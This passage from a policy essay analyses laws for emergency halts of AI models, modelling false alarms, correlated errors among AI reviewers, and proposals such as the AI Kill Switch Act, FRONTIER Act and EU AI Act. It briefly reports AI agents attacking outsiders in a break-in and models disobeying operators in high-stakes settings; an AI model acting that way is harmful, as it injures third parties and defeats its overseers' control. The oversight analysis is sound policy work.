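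Volcanologists have tried this kind of calculation on real events. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) ran eruption forecasts over past seismic records from five volcanoes and compared the cost of false alarms with the losses that warnings could have prevented. For Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, they assumed that each false alarm cost $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five caused a $20 million catastrophe, so a missed eruption cost on average eight times as much as a false alarm. Acting on the forecasts would have reduced total costs by about 36%. For Mount Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, the saving was about 90%, despite 40 false alarms.

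These estimates are retrospective and assume that people would have obeyed every warning. Closing the paths up Ontake also costs far less than shutting down a widely used AI model. The results support frequent, inexpensive restrictions on AI systems much more than they support frequent shutdowns.

### Acting alone, then confirming

A law can also let one body halt a system immediately and require another to confirm the halt afterwards. In June 2026, the Commerce Department acted first, but no independent body had to confirm its order afterwards.

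In the model, the single body starts 116 halts without waiting for a second check, of which 98 are wrongful and 18 are justified. An independent reviewer with the same accuracy then lifts 88.2 of the wrongful halts and 1.8 of the justified ones. That leaves 9.8 wrongful halts and 16.2 justified ones, the same result as if both bodies had to agree before a halt began.

The two arrangements differ only in what happens during the review. During that period, acting first stops 18 dangerous systems and switches off 98 harmless ones. Acting first is worthwhile if 18*D* is greater than 98*C*, so *D* must again be more than about 5.4 times *C*.

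It is hard to avoid putting the 1.8 dangerous systems back into use. The reviewer disagrees with the original decision in 90 cases, and only 1.8 of those involve a real danger. That is 2%, the same share as before anyone examined the systems, because the two opposing verdicts cancel out. Keeping all 90 systems off would make sense only if each real danger would do more than 49 times as much damage as a continued wrongful halt. If a danger might be that severe, the reviewer could replace the halt with close monitoring or a narrower restriction.

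### Reviewers who repeat the first mistake

All this assumes that the reviewer forms its own view. Suppose instead that it endorses 90% of the first body's orders, whatever the facts. It then lifts only 9.8 of the 98 wrongful halts, along with 1.8 of the justified ones. The government could get the same result by cancelling one order in ten at random. The reviewer's endorsement would also be no evidence that a halt was justified, because 16% of halts would be justified both before and after the review.

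This degree of deference is realistic. Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a dose of medicine. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports a study of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children. According to a later review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, the study found that even where nurses did over 90% of the required double-checks, only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

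Courts also defer to the first decision-maker. Posner wrote that appeal judges should give a preliminary injunction substantial deference, partly because the original judge had to act in haste. Haste is an understandable reason to sympathize with the judge, but it also makes a mistake more likely.

Reviewers can make the same errors without deferring to anyone. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, added correlated errors to Sah and Stiglitz's theory and measured them in 28 language models. The models cast 174,384 votes on questions with known answers, such as whether a computer program was correct. When asked again, the same model nearly always repeated its errors. Openly available models from different families had an average error correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they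 coincide.

If the two bodies in the halt model had errors correlated at 0.6, they would both judge the same harmless system dangerous about 3.9% of the time instead of 1%. The reviewer would then lift about 60 of the 98 wrongful halts instead of 88.

| Reviewer | Wrongful halts lifted (of 98) | Justified halts lifted (of 18) | Share of remaining halts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 90% accurate | 88.2 | 1.8 | 62% |
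| Independent, 70% accurate | 68.6 | 5.4 | 30% |
| 90% accurate, errors correlated at 0.6 | About 60 | About 1.2 | 31% |
| Endorses 90% of orders regardless of the facts | 9.8 | 1.8 | 16% |

Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, the majority of a very large committee would almost never be wrong. Li and Hai show that when errors are correlated, the majority's error rate can't fall below Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*a*)/√*ρ*), however large the committee, where *a* is each member's accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For members who are 90% accurate and correlated at 0.6, the limit is about 4.9%, roughly half the error rate of a single member.

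*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found much the same in a real panel, where nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one.

These studies measured language models, not regulators. But regulators may use language models to read logs and review code, and two agencies that use the same model could easily repeat its errors. Human reviewers also share errors when they rely on the same source. For example, if the developer's logs are incomplete, every agency that relies on them will miss the same information.

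A reviewer therefore most needs the ability to recognise the first body's mistakes, which depends mainly on independence. A reviewer who is 70% accurate but fully independent lifts seven times as many wrongful halts as the deferential reviewer. It also lifts three times as many justified halts, so it is the better choice only if a missed danger does less than about 16 times as much harm as a lasting wrongful halt.

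In a randomised simulation, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026) found that independent checks helped experienced nurses detect more errors but did not help nurses early in their careers. The checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. They were also prone to social loafing, in which people try less hard because somebody else shares the task.

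The remedy recommended for nurses would also work for AI regulators. The second nurse should compare the dose with the doctor's original order before seeing the first nurse's conclusion. Likewise, the reviewer of an emergency halt should get the logs and access to the model, and write down a provisional view, before reading the reasons for the halt. The reviewer should also have its own testers. This would take longer than reading the report from the body that ordered the halt, but a reviewer who only reads that report adds little.

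### Several bodies that can each act alone

Giving more bodies the power to order a halt makes a missed danger less likely, but it also makes a mistaken halt more likely. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when each member of a group can take an action alone, the group will act too often, even if every member wants only the common good. This happens because the member with the most favourable view of the action decides for everyone.

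If each of *N* bodies has an independent chance *e* of judging a harmless system dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ. Five bodies that are each wrong 10% of the time would halt a harmless system 41% of the time. In the model, they would halt about 401 of the 980 harmless systems, even if no one were careless or malicious.

Assuming a fixed error rate obscures which AI systems are most likely to be halted by mistake. In the fuller version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, each agent's estimate of an action's value contains a random error, so agents most often misjudge actions that are only slightly harmful. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single agent wrongly favours the action about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. The AI systems most likely to be halted by mistake would be those that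 look suspicious for innocent reasons, such as a tool that searches for software flaws so that its users can fix them.

The reverse problem arises when any member can veto an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If five bodies all had to agree before a halt, they would stop a real danger only 59% of the time.

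In theory, a rule that three of five independent bodies must agree would stop 19.8 of the 20 real dangers and wrongly halt only 8.4 harmless systems. Both figures are better than those for a rule that two bodies must agree. But five separate reviews could take a long time, and the bodies would have to be independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, even a committee with unlimited members would wrongly halt about 48 systems. A majority vote is probably more useful for confirming a halt than for starting one.

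Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less ready to act alone. They could pool their information, ask why others with the same evidence have not acted, or defer to a vote or to one designated decision-maker. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias, but not that person's own errors. A law can therefore remove the unilateralist's curse just by giving the power to a single body.

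One objection is that lone dissenters are sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than their failures. They add that the bias towards acting alone exists even if mavericks have done more good than harm.

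For emergency halts, it is better to limit how long one person's decision lasts. It would be reasonable to let one official order a short halt and require other bodies to agree before extending it. An official could then still act on a danger that no one else had noticed. The unilateralist's curse, the risk that one person's misjudgment leads to an action others would have rejected, is worse when the action is irreversible. A two-day halt is mostly reversible, unlike publishing a model's weights.

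Developers face the same problem when each can decide to build or release a dangerous system. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will go ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses an economic model to study a race to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, when a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, it has more reason to move first the worse it expects the catastrophe to be.

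In the 2025 model, this is treated as a case of the unilateralist's curse, but its cause is different. In Bostrom and colleagues' work, the agents make honest mistakes about whether an action is good, so pooling their judgements would help. The racing developers are reacting to each other, and would need assurance that their rivals had stopped too, which an emergency order against one developer doesn't give.

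Sharing a power can also make people less likely to use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on interrupting AI systems, describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, which anyone could have used, and he died ten days later.

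The halt model assumes that each body acts on what it sees. Suppose instead that two regulators with the power to halt each expect the other to act, so each stops only 60% of real dangers instead of 90%. Together they would stop 84%, less than the 90% that one regulator would stop if it knew nobody else would act. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, written after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, similarly warned that more guards at nuclear facilities might produce less security. A law that gives several bodies the power to halt should also specify which of them has a duty to respond first.

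### Where the model is weakest

The results depend heavily on the number of real dangers, which is unknown. If 100 of the 1,000 suspected incidents were real, half of the single body's halts would be justified, and it should act first whenever *D* exceeded *C*. If only two were real, *D* would have to be more than about 55 times *C*.

Incident records can't yet settle how to weigh speed against a second check. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system, which suggests that failure to act is common. But a database of harms leaves out false suspicions and many dangers that somebody stopped in time, so it can't show how often a suspicion is right. The two models came from different laboratories, but Li and Hai's results suggest that they may still have made some of the same errors.

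The rule can allow too many halts when the feared harm is irreversible. If waiting could do 1,000 times as much damage as a wrongful halt, the rule favours acting whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.1%. An official could then justify almost any halt by imagining a terrible enough outcome. The law should therefore also require a minimum standard of evidence, however large the feared harm.

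A wrongful halt can do permanent damage too, for instance if a start-up fails while its only product is offline. Posner thought a court should count the costs of pushing a firm into bankruptcy, but not all of its shareholders' losses, because bankruptcy partly just moves assets from one group to another.

The model also uses fixed error rates, but developers will adapt. A company that learns which signs officials look for can hide them or keep fewer logs. If the single body then recognised only 60% of real dangers, with the same number of false alarms, *D* would have to exceed about 8.2 times *C* instead of 5.4. Competitors could also report harmless incidents to get a rival's system halted. If such reports doubled the number of harmless cases, the original ratio of 5.4 would double to 10.9.

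Repeated false alarms may also reduce trust. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how designers of safety alarms set low thresholds to avoid missing anything, which produces many false alarms. Operators then trust the alarms less and respond more slowly. But the evidence is mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings whether they were reliable or not, and some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

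A company can't ignore a legal order as easily as a driver can ignore a beep. The people more likely to lose trust are judges and legislators, who could narrow the power after a run of mistakes, and officials, who might hesitate to use it again. Ardid and colleagues recommend more cautious warning thresholds for volcanoes only if the authorities can keep the public's trust despite the extra alerts. An AI regulator would find it difficult to keep trust if 84% of its first decisions were wrong, as the single body's were, unless it corrected its mistakes quickly and openly. Publishing the result of every review would help, and would start to provide the missing data on how often a suspected danger is real.

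## Choosing who may give the order

Most of the proposals give the power to order a halt to the executive branch. A minister can act within the hour, but may want a company stopped for reasons unrelated to the emergency. Judges are harder to influence, but they can do nothing until somebody brings a case, and few of them know much about AI.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who gives the order | Whose agreement is needed first |
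|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Nobody's, but the Secretary must consult two other officials |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, DC | The Commerce Department has to ask for the order |
| California's report | State officials | Nobody's |
| California initiative 25-0034 | A new seven-member commission | Nobody's outside the commission |
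| EU AI Act | European Commission | Nobody's, but it informs or consults a board of member states |

The FRONTIER Act would give the power to order a halt to the Commerce Secretary, and the British amendment would give it to the Secretary of State, who at least has to answer questions in Parliament.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. This could bring in useful facts, because the government's AI testers work in the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies may know who is behind an attack. But the president appoints all three officials and can dismiss them, so they are unlikely to resist an order the president wants. The bill also doesn't require written advice, so Congress might never learn that an adviser had objected.

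California's report is less specific. UA.News and CalMatters both describe the power as belonging to "state officials", so a legislator would have to specify which ones. The Office of Emergency Services is an obvious candidate, but it would then be investigating its own decisions, because the report also proposes that it investigate every shutdown afterward and draw lessons from it.

Oldham's ballot initiative does the most to limit politicians' influence. The governor would appoint three commissioners, the attorney general two, and the two houses of the legislature one each. They would serve six-year terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. Nobody who had held a senior job at a large AI company in the previous three years could serve, and commissioners could not work for such a company for five years after leaving.

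The commission could still be partisan, because a governor and an attorney general from the same party would choose five of its seven members. The attorney general, who would choose two members under the initiative, may also be in court against a company whose models the commission could halt. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reports.

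A commission is also slower than a single official. The initiative's emergency clause sets no voting rule of its own, so the commissioners would presumably have to meet and vote. They might have to do so on a weekend, with some members recused because they used to work for the company. A drafter could let the chair act alone until the others can meet.

In return, the state would get a body with its own experts. The initiative lets the commission pay AI specialists more than normal state salaries. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects the scheme to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which the companies would cover through compulsory fees.

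### The EU AI Act's route

The EU AI Act separates the people who raise the alarm from the people who give the order. Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send a *qualified alert* to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel may do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the Act's most heavily regulated class, models with systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate, after informing a board with a representative from each member state.

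The Commission would normally start by asking the developer for documents. If these don't show whether the developer is following the rules, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the European AI Board. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. The US government, by comparison, acted in June mainly on a report from one of Anthropic's investors.

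Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can talk to the developer first. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

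These articles set no deadline for the Commission, so going from an alert to a recall could take months. But the Commission may be able to act faster. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not mention an evaluation. Developers also get at least ten working days to respond before a measure, except in urgent cases. The Commission could therefore argue that it may order a recall within days. A developer would reply that it is absurd to require less evidence for a recall than for a measure to reduce the risk, and a cautious Commission would probably evaluate first.

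The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission probably could not have used Article 93 against the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

These powers are at most a few months old, so they have almost no track record. Their most obvious weakness is that the panel can warn the Commission but cannot make it act or even reply. A country that copied the panel should require a written answer within a fixed time, such as 24 hours for an urgent alert. The idea is worth copying because in June, a formal right of alert, with a duty to reply, would have given the US government's own testers at CAISI a way to be heard.

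### Two shared decisions with short deadlines

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, lets the US government seize a failing financial company whose collapse would endanger the whole system. Several bodies have to agree:

1. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must each recommend the seizure by a two-thirds vote. Other agencies replace the FDIC for brokers and insurers.
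2. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the president, must find that the company is in default or close to it, that its failure would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private rescue is available, among other things.
3. If the company's board does not consent, the Treasury Secretary must petition the federal district court in Washington, which holds a confidential hearing.
4. The court has 24 hours to rule. If it misses the deadline, the government wins automatically.

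The judge decides only whether it was arbitrary and capricious to find that the company was a financial company and that it was in default or in danger of default. A judge can check both points against the company's accounts in a day. It is much harder to determine whether an AI model is about to cause a catastrophe, and a judge with 24 hours to decide might often run out of time. An AI law with the same deadline should give the judge an equally narrow question, such as whether a system is attacking outsiders and whether its developer has stopped it.

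The government has never used this procedure, but it has used a related one that requires the same two board votes and the Treasury Secretary's approval and doesn't involve a court. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, and by Sunday evening both boards and the Secretary had agreed to protect its uninsured depositors. Several bodies can therefore reach agreement within a weekend. However, these officials already knew the banking system well, and they were giving depositors money. They would probably have found it harder to agree to take a company away from its shareholders.

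The Chemical Weapons Convention puts the burden on states that object to an inspection. Any member state can demand a *challenge inspection* of a site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Blocking it takes 31 votes, so a state cannot stop an inspection by persuading a few allies to abstain.

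No state has demanded a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. A government that did so would have to accuse another state openly, perhaps reveal how its spies had found out, and risk embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing. The accused state might also demand an inspection in return. Lowering the number of votes needed would not solve any of these problems. States that suspected a violation have preferred to ask questions privately or, when the suspect was Syria, to support a separate fact-finding mission.

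If the second body does nothing, the seizure goes ahead under Dodd-Frank and the inspection goes ahead under the Convention. Under Anthropic's draft, a model would keep running until a judge ruled, and the press accounts mention no deadline for the ruling. If the danger is urgent, a deadline matters at least as much as the choice of judge.

An inspection also does far less harm than a shutdown if the suspicion is wrong. An AI law could follow the Convention for milder measures, so that a demand for logs or model access would take effect unless a second body quickly objected. It could keep the stricter procedure for stopping a model altogether.

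### Misusing the power

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence so far of how officials might use a security power against an AI company. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic made the disagreement public on 26 February 2026. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

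The government had historically kept the supply-chain risk label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The label forced military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic and put at risk a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation* reported that Anthropic told the court in March it knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using its technology.

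The government used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March. Her order left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On 27 August she blocked the designation permanently, ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

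She had considerable evidence. An internal Pentagon memorandum had raised Anthropic's risk level because of the company's dealings with the press. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology. It is hard to believe he thought the company was both essential to national security and likely to sabotage it.

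The appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from doing things government users asked for, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might fail when needed. The majority also thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

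Anthropic has challenged that ruling, but the second designation still stood as of mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The firm says the government only had to win once.

The Pentagon had good reason not to buy a product that might refuse an order, but it could have chosen another supplier. The appeals court's reasoning is worryingly broad. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Nearly every AI developer trains its models and can update them, so an official could use this test against almost any of them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses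 Broad Interpretation* (2026) adds that the government does not have to show hostile intent.

A similar problem could arise under the AI Kill Switch Act. Its examples of loss of control include a system that disobeys its developer or operator in a "high-stakes context". If the Pentagon operated Claude, and Claude refused an order because Anthropic had trained it to refuse, an official could call the refusal a loss of control. A shutdown law could then punish a developer for building in a safety restriction. The sponsors could easily prevent this by excluding refusals that the developer intended.

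The case also shows the value of hearing from the company before acting. According to Mondaq, Lin found that the Pentagon had based its risk assessment on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled". An hour's call between engineers might have been enough to clear it up. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to comply with the June order and received no explanation.

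Courts are slow to correct this kind of mistake. Lin first blocked the designation about four weeks after Hegseth announced it, and the dispute was still going nearly nine months after the announcement. MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* (2026) lists three options that Congress's research service set out in July: more oversight, new legislation, or waiting for the courts. Since then, courts have ruled in opposite ways under two different statutes, which makes waiting look less attractive.

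An official can also abuse the power to make exceptions. In late June, only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6. CNA reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but said he disliked "the government picking the customers". His company would have liked to sell to everyone, but he has a point. A firm that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors gains an advantage, so the official who chooses the customers can reward friends without halting anything. An order that leaves some customers with access should set out criteria that any customer can try to meet, such as having a security team that can contain the model.

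Amodei has asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In the essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he wanted the government to be able to block a model if a third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks. An official would then need outside evidence before acting. This requirement wouldn't prevent favouritism by itself, because an official could order an assessment of one company's model and ignore its rivals' models. To prevent that, the assessor would need to test comparable models too.

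In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt measured how easily constitutions let governments declare a state of emergency and how much extra power the executive then gains. They compared these measures with deaths from natural disasters, controlling for the severity of each disaster. More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages, and the results were worse where an emergency was easier to declare. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext for increasing their power.

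The study found a correlation, and countries with generous emergency powers may respond badly to disasters for other reasons, such as weak institutions. A power over a whole country is also much broader than an order against one AI model. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that stronger powers that are easier to use will make people safer. It also supports requiring someone other than the executive to agree.

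### Failing to use the power

American regulators have been able to suspend dangerous medicines and pesticides immediately for decades, and have hardly ever done so.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally offer a medicine's maker a hearing before taking the medicine off the market. The health secretary can suspend sales sooner if the medicine is an "imminent hazard to the public health". The only known use of this power was against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, asked for a suspension in April 1977. Joseph Califano, then the health secretary, ordered one in July, but delayed its start by about 90 days so that doctors could move their patients to other treatments.

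The secretary has rarely used this power, partly because companies usually withdraw a drug themselves when the evidence turns against it, as Merck did with the painkiller Vioxx in 2004. Another reason is that the law forbids the secretary to delegate the power, so the FDA's scientists, who know the evidence best, have to persuade a politician. Patients will complain immediately if a politician suspends a useful drug, but the deaths from leaving a dangerous one on sale may be hard to trace.

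The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar power over pesticides. In August 2024 it issued its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years, against DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions, because exposure during pregnancy could harm unborn babies.

In 2013 the agency asked AMVAC, the manufacturer of DCPA, for more than 20 studies, including one on the thyroid that was due by January 2016. AMVAC submitted that study in August 2022, after the agency had threatened to suspend the product for missing data. The agency's power to suspend DCPA immediately was therefore of little use while the company held the evidence, and even after receiving the study, the agency took two years to order the emergency suspension.

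A regulator may not have to use an emergency power if threatening to use it works, so rare use doesn't prove that regulators are too timid. The threat of suspension eventually got AMVAC to hand over its study. But patients kept taking phenformin for months after the petition, and farm workers handled DCPA for years while the agency waited. In these two cases, at least, regulators probably used the power too late.

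AI companies may be less willing than drug companies to withdraw a product voluntarily, because they could lose their lead in a few weeks. Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 in June, although OpenAI paused much of its own work after the Hugging Face break-in. The government took its strongest action of the summer against a company whose model had not hurt anyone, while the company whose agents had attacked somebody decided for itself what to stop. An official with the power to order a halt can therefore use it wrongly in one case and leave the decision to the developer in another.

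Anthropic's draft is especially vulnerable to inaction. According to The News International, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to suspend a model after an outside evaluator reported an imminent risk. But accounts of the draft do not describe any duty to ask. If the Commerce Secretary ignored the warning, perhaps because the president disliked anything that slowed the industry, no other federal agency could step in, because the draft would bar them all from stopping the model. A second official, such as the attorney general, should be able to go to the judge if Commerce has not done so within a day. The evaluator could have the same right.

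### Whether a judge should go first

The bill Anthropic wrote would apply to the company itself, and several clauses work in its favor. Before ordering a halt, the government would need evidence of a very large disaster, a judge's order and the cooperation of one particular department. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. According to Business Today, the draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Together these clauses would make a halt unlikely, though each can be defended separately.

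That is a reason to examine the clauses carefully, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong. Anthropic has also experienced a hurried order and a supply-chain designation that one court called baseless, so it knows better than most companies what can go wrong. A useful test is whether a drafter with no stake in the industry would choose the same clause.

A drafter might well want a judge to give the order. Federal judges serve for life, so a president cannot dismiss one for refusing to issue it. The government would also have to put its evidence in writing and explain why it was acting against one developer and not its competitors. In June, a judge could have insisted on a comparison with other public models.

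Judges also make mistakes and often defer to the government on national security. The appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's second designation would hear appeals from the district court named in Anthropic's draft. A judge would need experts to interpret a model's logs, and in the first hours most of those experts would probably work for the government or the developer. The court could keep a list of independent specialists, perhaps drawn from a body like the EU's scientific panel.

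The usual objection to involving a judge is delay, but the length of the delay depends on the procedure. American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and without hearing the other side if there is no time. With Dodd-Frank's 24-hour limit, if the government had filed a petition on the morning of Friday 12 June, the judge would have ruled by Saturday morning. Lutnick's order took Fable 5 offline on Friday night, so waiting for the judge would have delayed the shutdown by about half a day. But even one day is a long wait during an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which was over within three days.

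American surveillance law has a workable answer to that problem. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent before getting a warrant, but must tell a judge on the special surveillance court at the time and apply for approval within seven days. An AI law could likewise let an official immediately cut off an AI agent's internet tools or suspend a single capability, while telling a judge at the same time. Only a judge could order a full shutdown, and would have to decide within 24 hours. If a system did need a full shutdown, this would take longer than under the AI Kill Switch Act, but the official could already have stopped much of the harm by then.

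Barring other agencies is harder to justify. The two supply-chain designations show why a developer would want a single procedure, since a government that loses under one law can try another. But the clause might not give Anthropic the protection it wants. As the press describes it, the clause forbids other agencies to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Hegseth's designations only kept Anthropic out of government work and suspended none of these. Strictly, neither did Lutnick's June letter, which only required a licence for foreign users.

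A better clause would cover any federal measure that in practice takes a model offline, whatever it is called. The clause should apply only if the main procedure has a deadline and more than one official can start that procedure. Otherwise, one unwilling department could block every attempt to stop a dangerous model.

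## Reviewing the order and ending it

An official who can halt a model before anyone else has checked the evidence will sometimes be wrong. The law therefore needs a way to correct mistakes and a rule for when the order ends. Drafters face seven choices, each with good reasons on both sides.

| Choice | Reason to favour the government | Reason to favour the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the order | The department that issued it knows the evidence and can start at once | That department has a motive to defend its own decision |
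| How soon | Testing a model properly takes time | A short halt can be over before a slow review begins |
| With what evidence | Disclosure may expose an informant or teach others the attack | A company can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen |
| Who has to prove the case | Early evidence is thin, and the developer holds most of it | Nobody can prove that a model is completely safe |
| Whether the order stands meanwhile | Suspending it could let the feared attack go ahead | Customers who leave may not come back |
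| When it lapses | The danger may outlast any date fixed in advance | Officials have little reason to end an order that costs them nothing |
| Who pays if it was wrong | Fear of a large bill may stop officials from acting | Officials may be careless if their mistakes are free |

These choices affect one another. Leaving an order in force during the review is much easier to defend if the review takes five days rather than 45.

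### The review clauses compared

| Proposal | Who reviews the order | In force during review? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary who issued it, then an appeals court | Yes | No date or condition |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department, then a district court once the order is final | Yes | After 45 days if provisional, or 90 days if final, with renewals |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge, before the order | No order until the judge rules | Press accounts mention no date |
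| California's report | A court | Yes, unless a judge suspends it | When the imminent danger has passed |
| British amendment | The High Court | Press accounts don't specify | After repairs and new monitoring |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request is treated as denied if there is no answer by then. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, apparently without asking the Secretary first. The bill sets no deadline for the court and doesn't require the Secretary to lift the order when the danger is over. It requires a report to Congress explaining the decision, but doesn't require the Secretary to give the company reasons. Appeals courts normally work from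 an agency's written record, so the judges might have very little to examine.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has much fuller clauses. Before issuing a provisional order, the Commerce Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent, but must explain why in writing. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the application. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. Renewing a final order requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

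The main weakness is that no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, the company could lose 45 days of business without any court deciding whether the order was lawful. The bill makes an exception only for claims that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A claim that a particular order punished a company for its opinions, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic, doesn't clearly fit. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims altogether, so they might hear the company anyway, but it would first have to argue that they could.

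Even once an order was final, the district court could suspend it only after determining that it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges can normally pause a measure when the challenger seems likely to win, but this wording appears to make them decide the case first. The company also could not challenge a final order by disobeying it, because the court could not re-examine the order's validity in an enforcement case, and a wilful violation carries up to 10 years in prison.

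The bill adds a remedy that Anthropic lacked in June. If officials used any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue at once. Officials might try to get around this by giving a different reason, such as the risk that the model would reach a hostile country.

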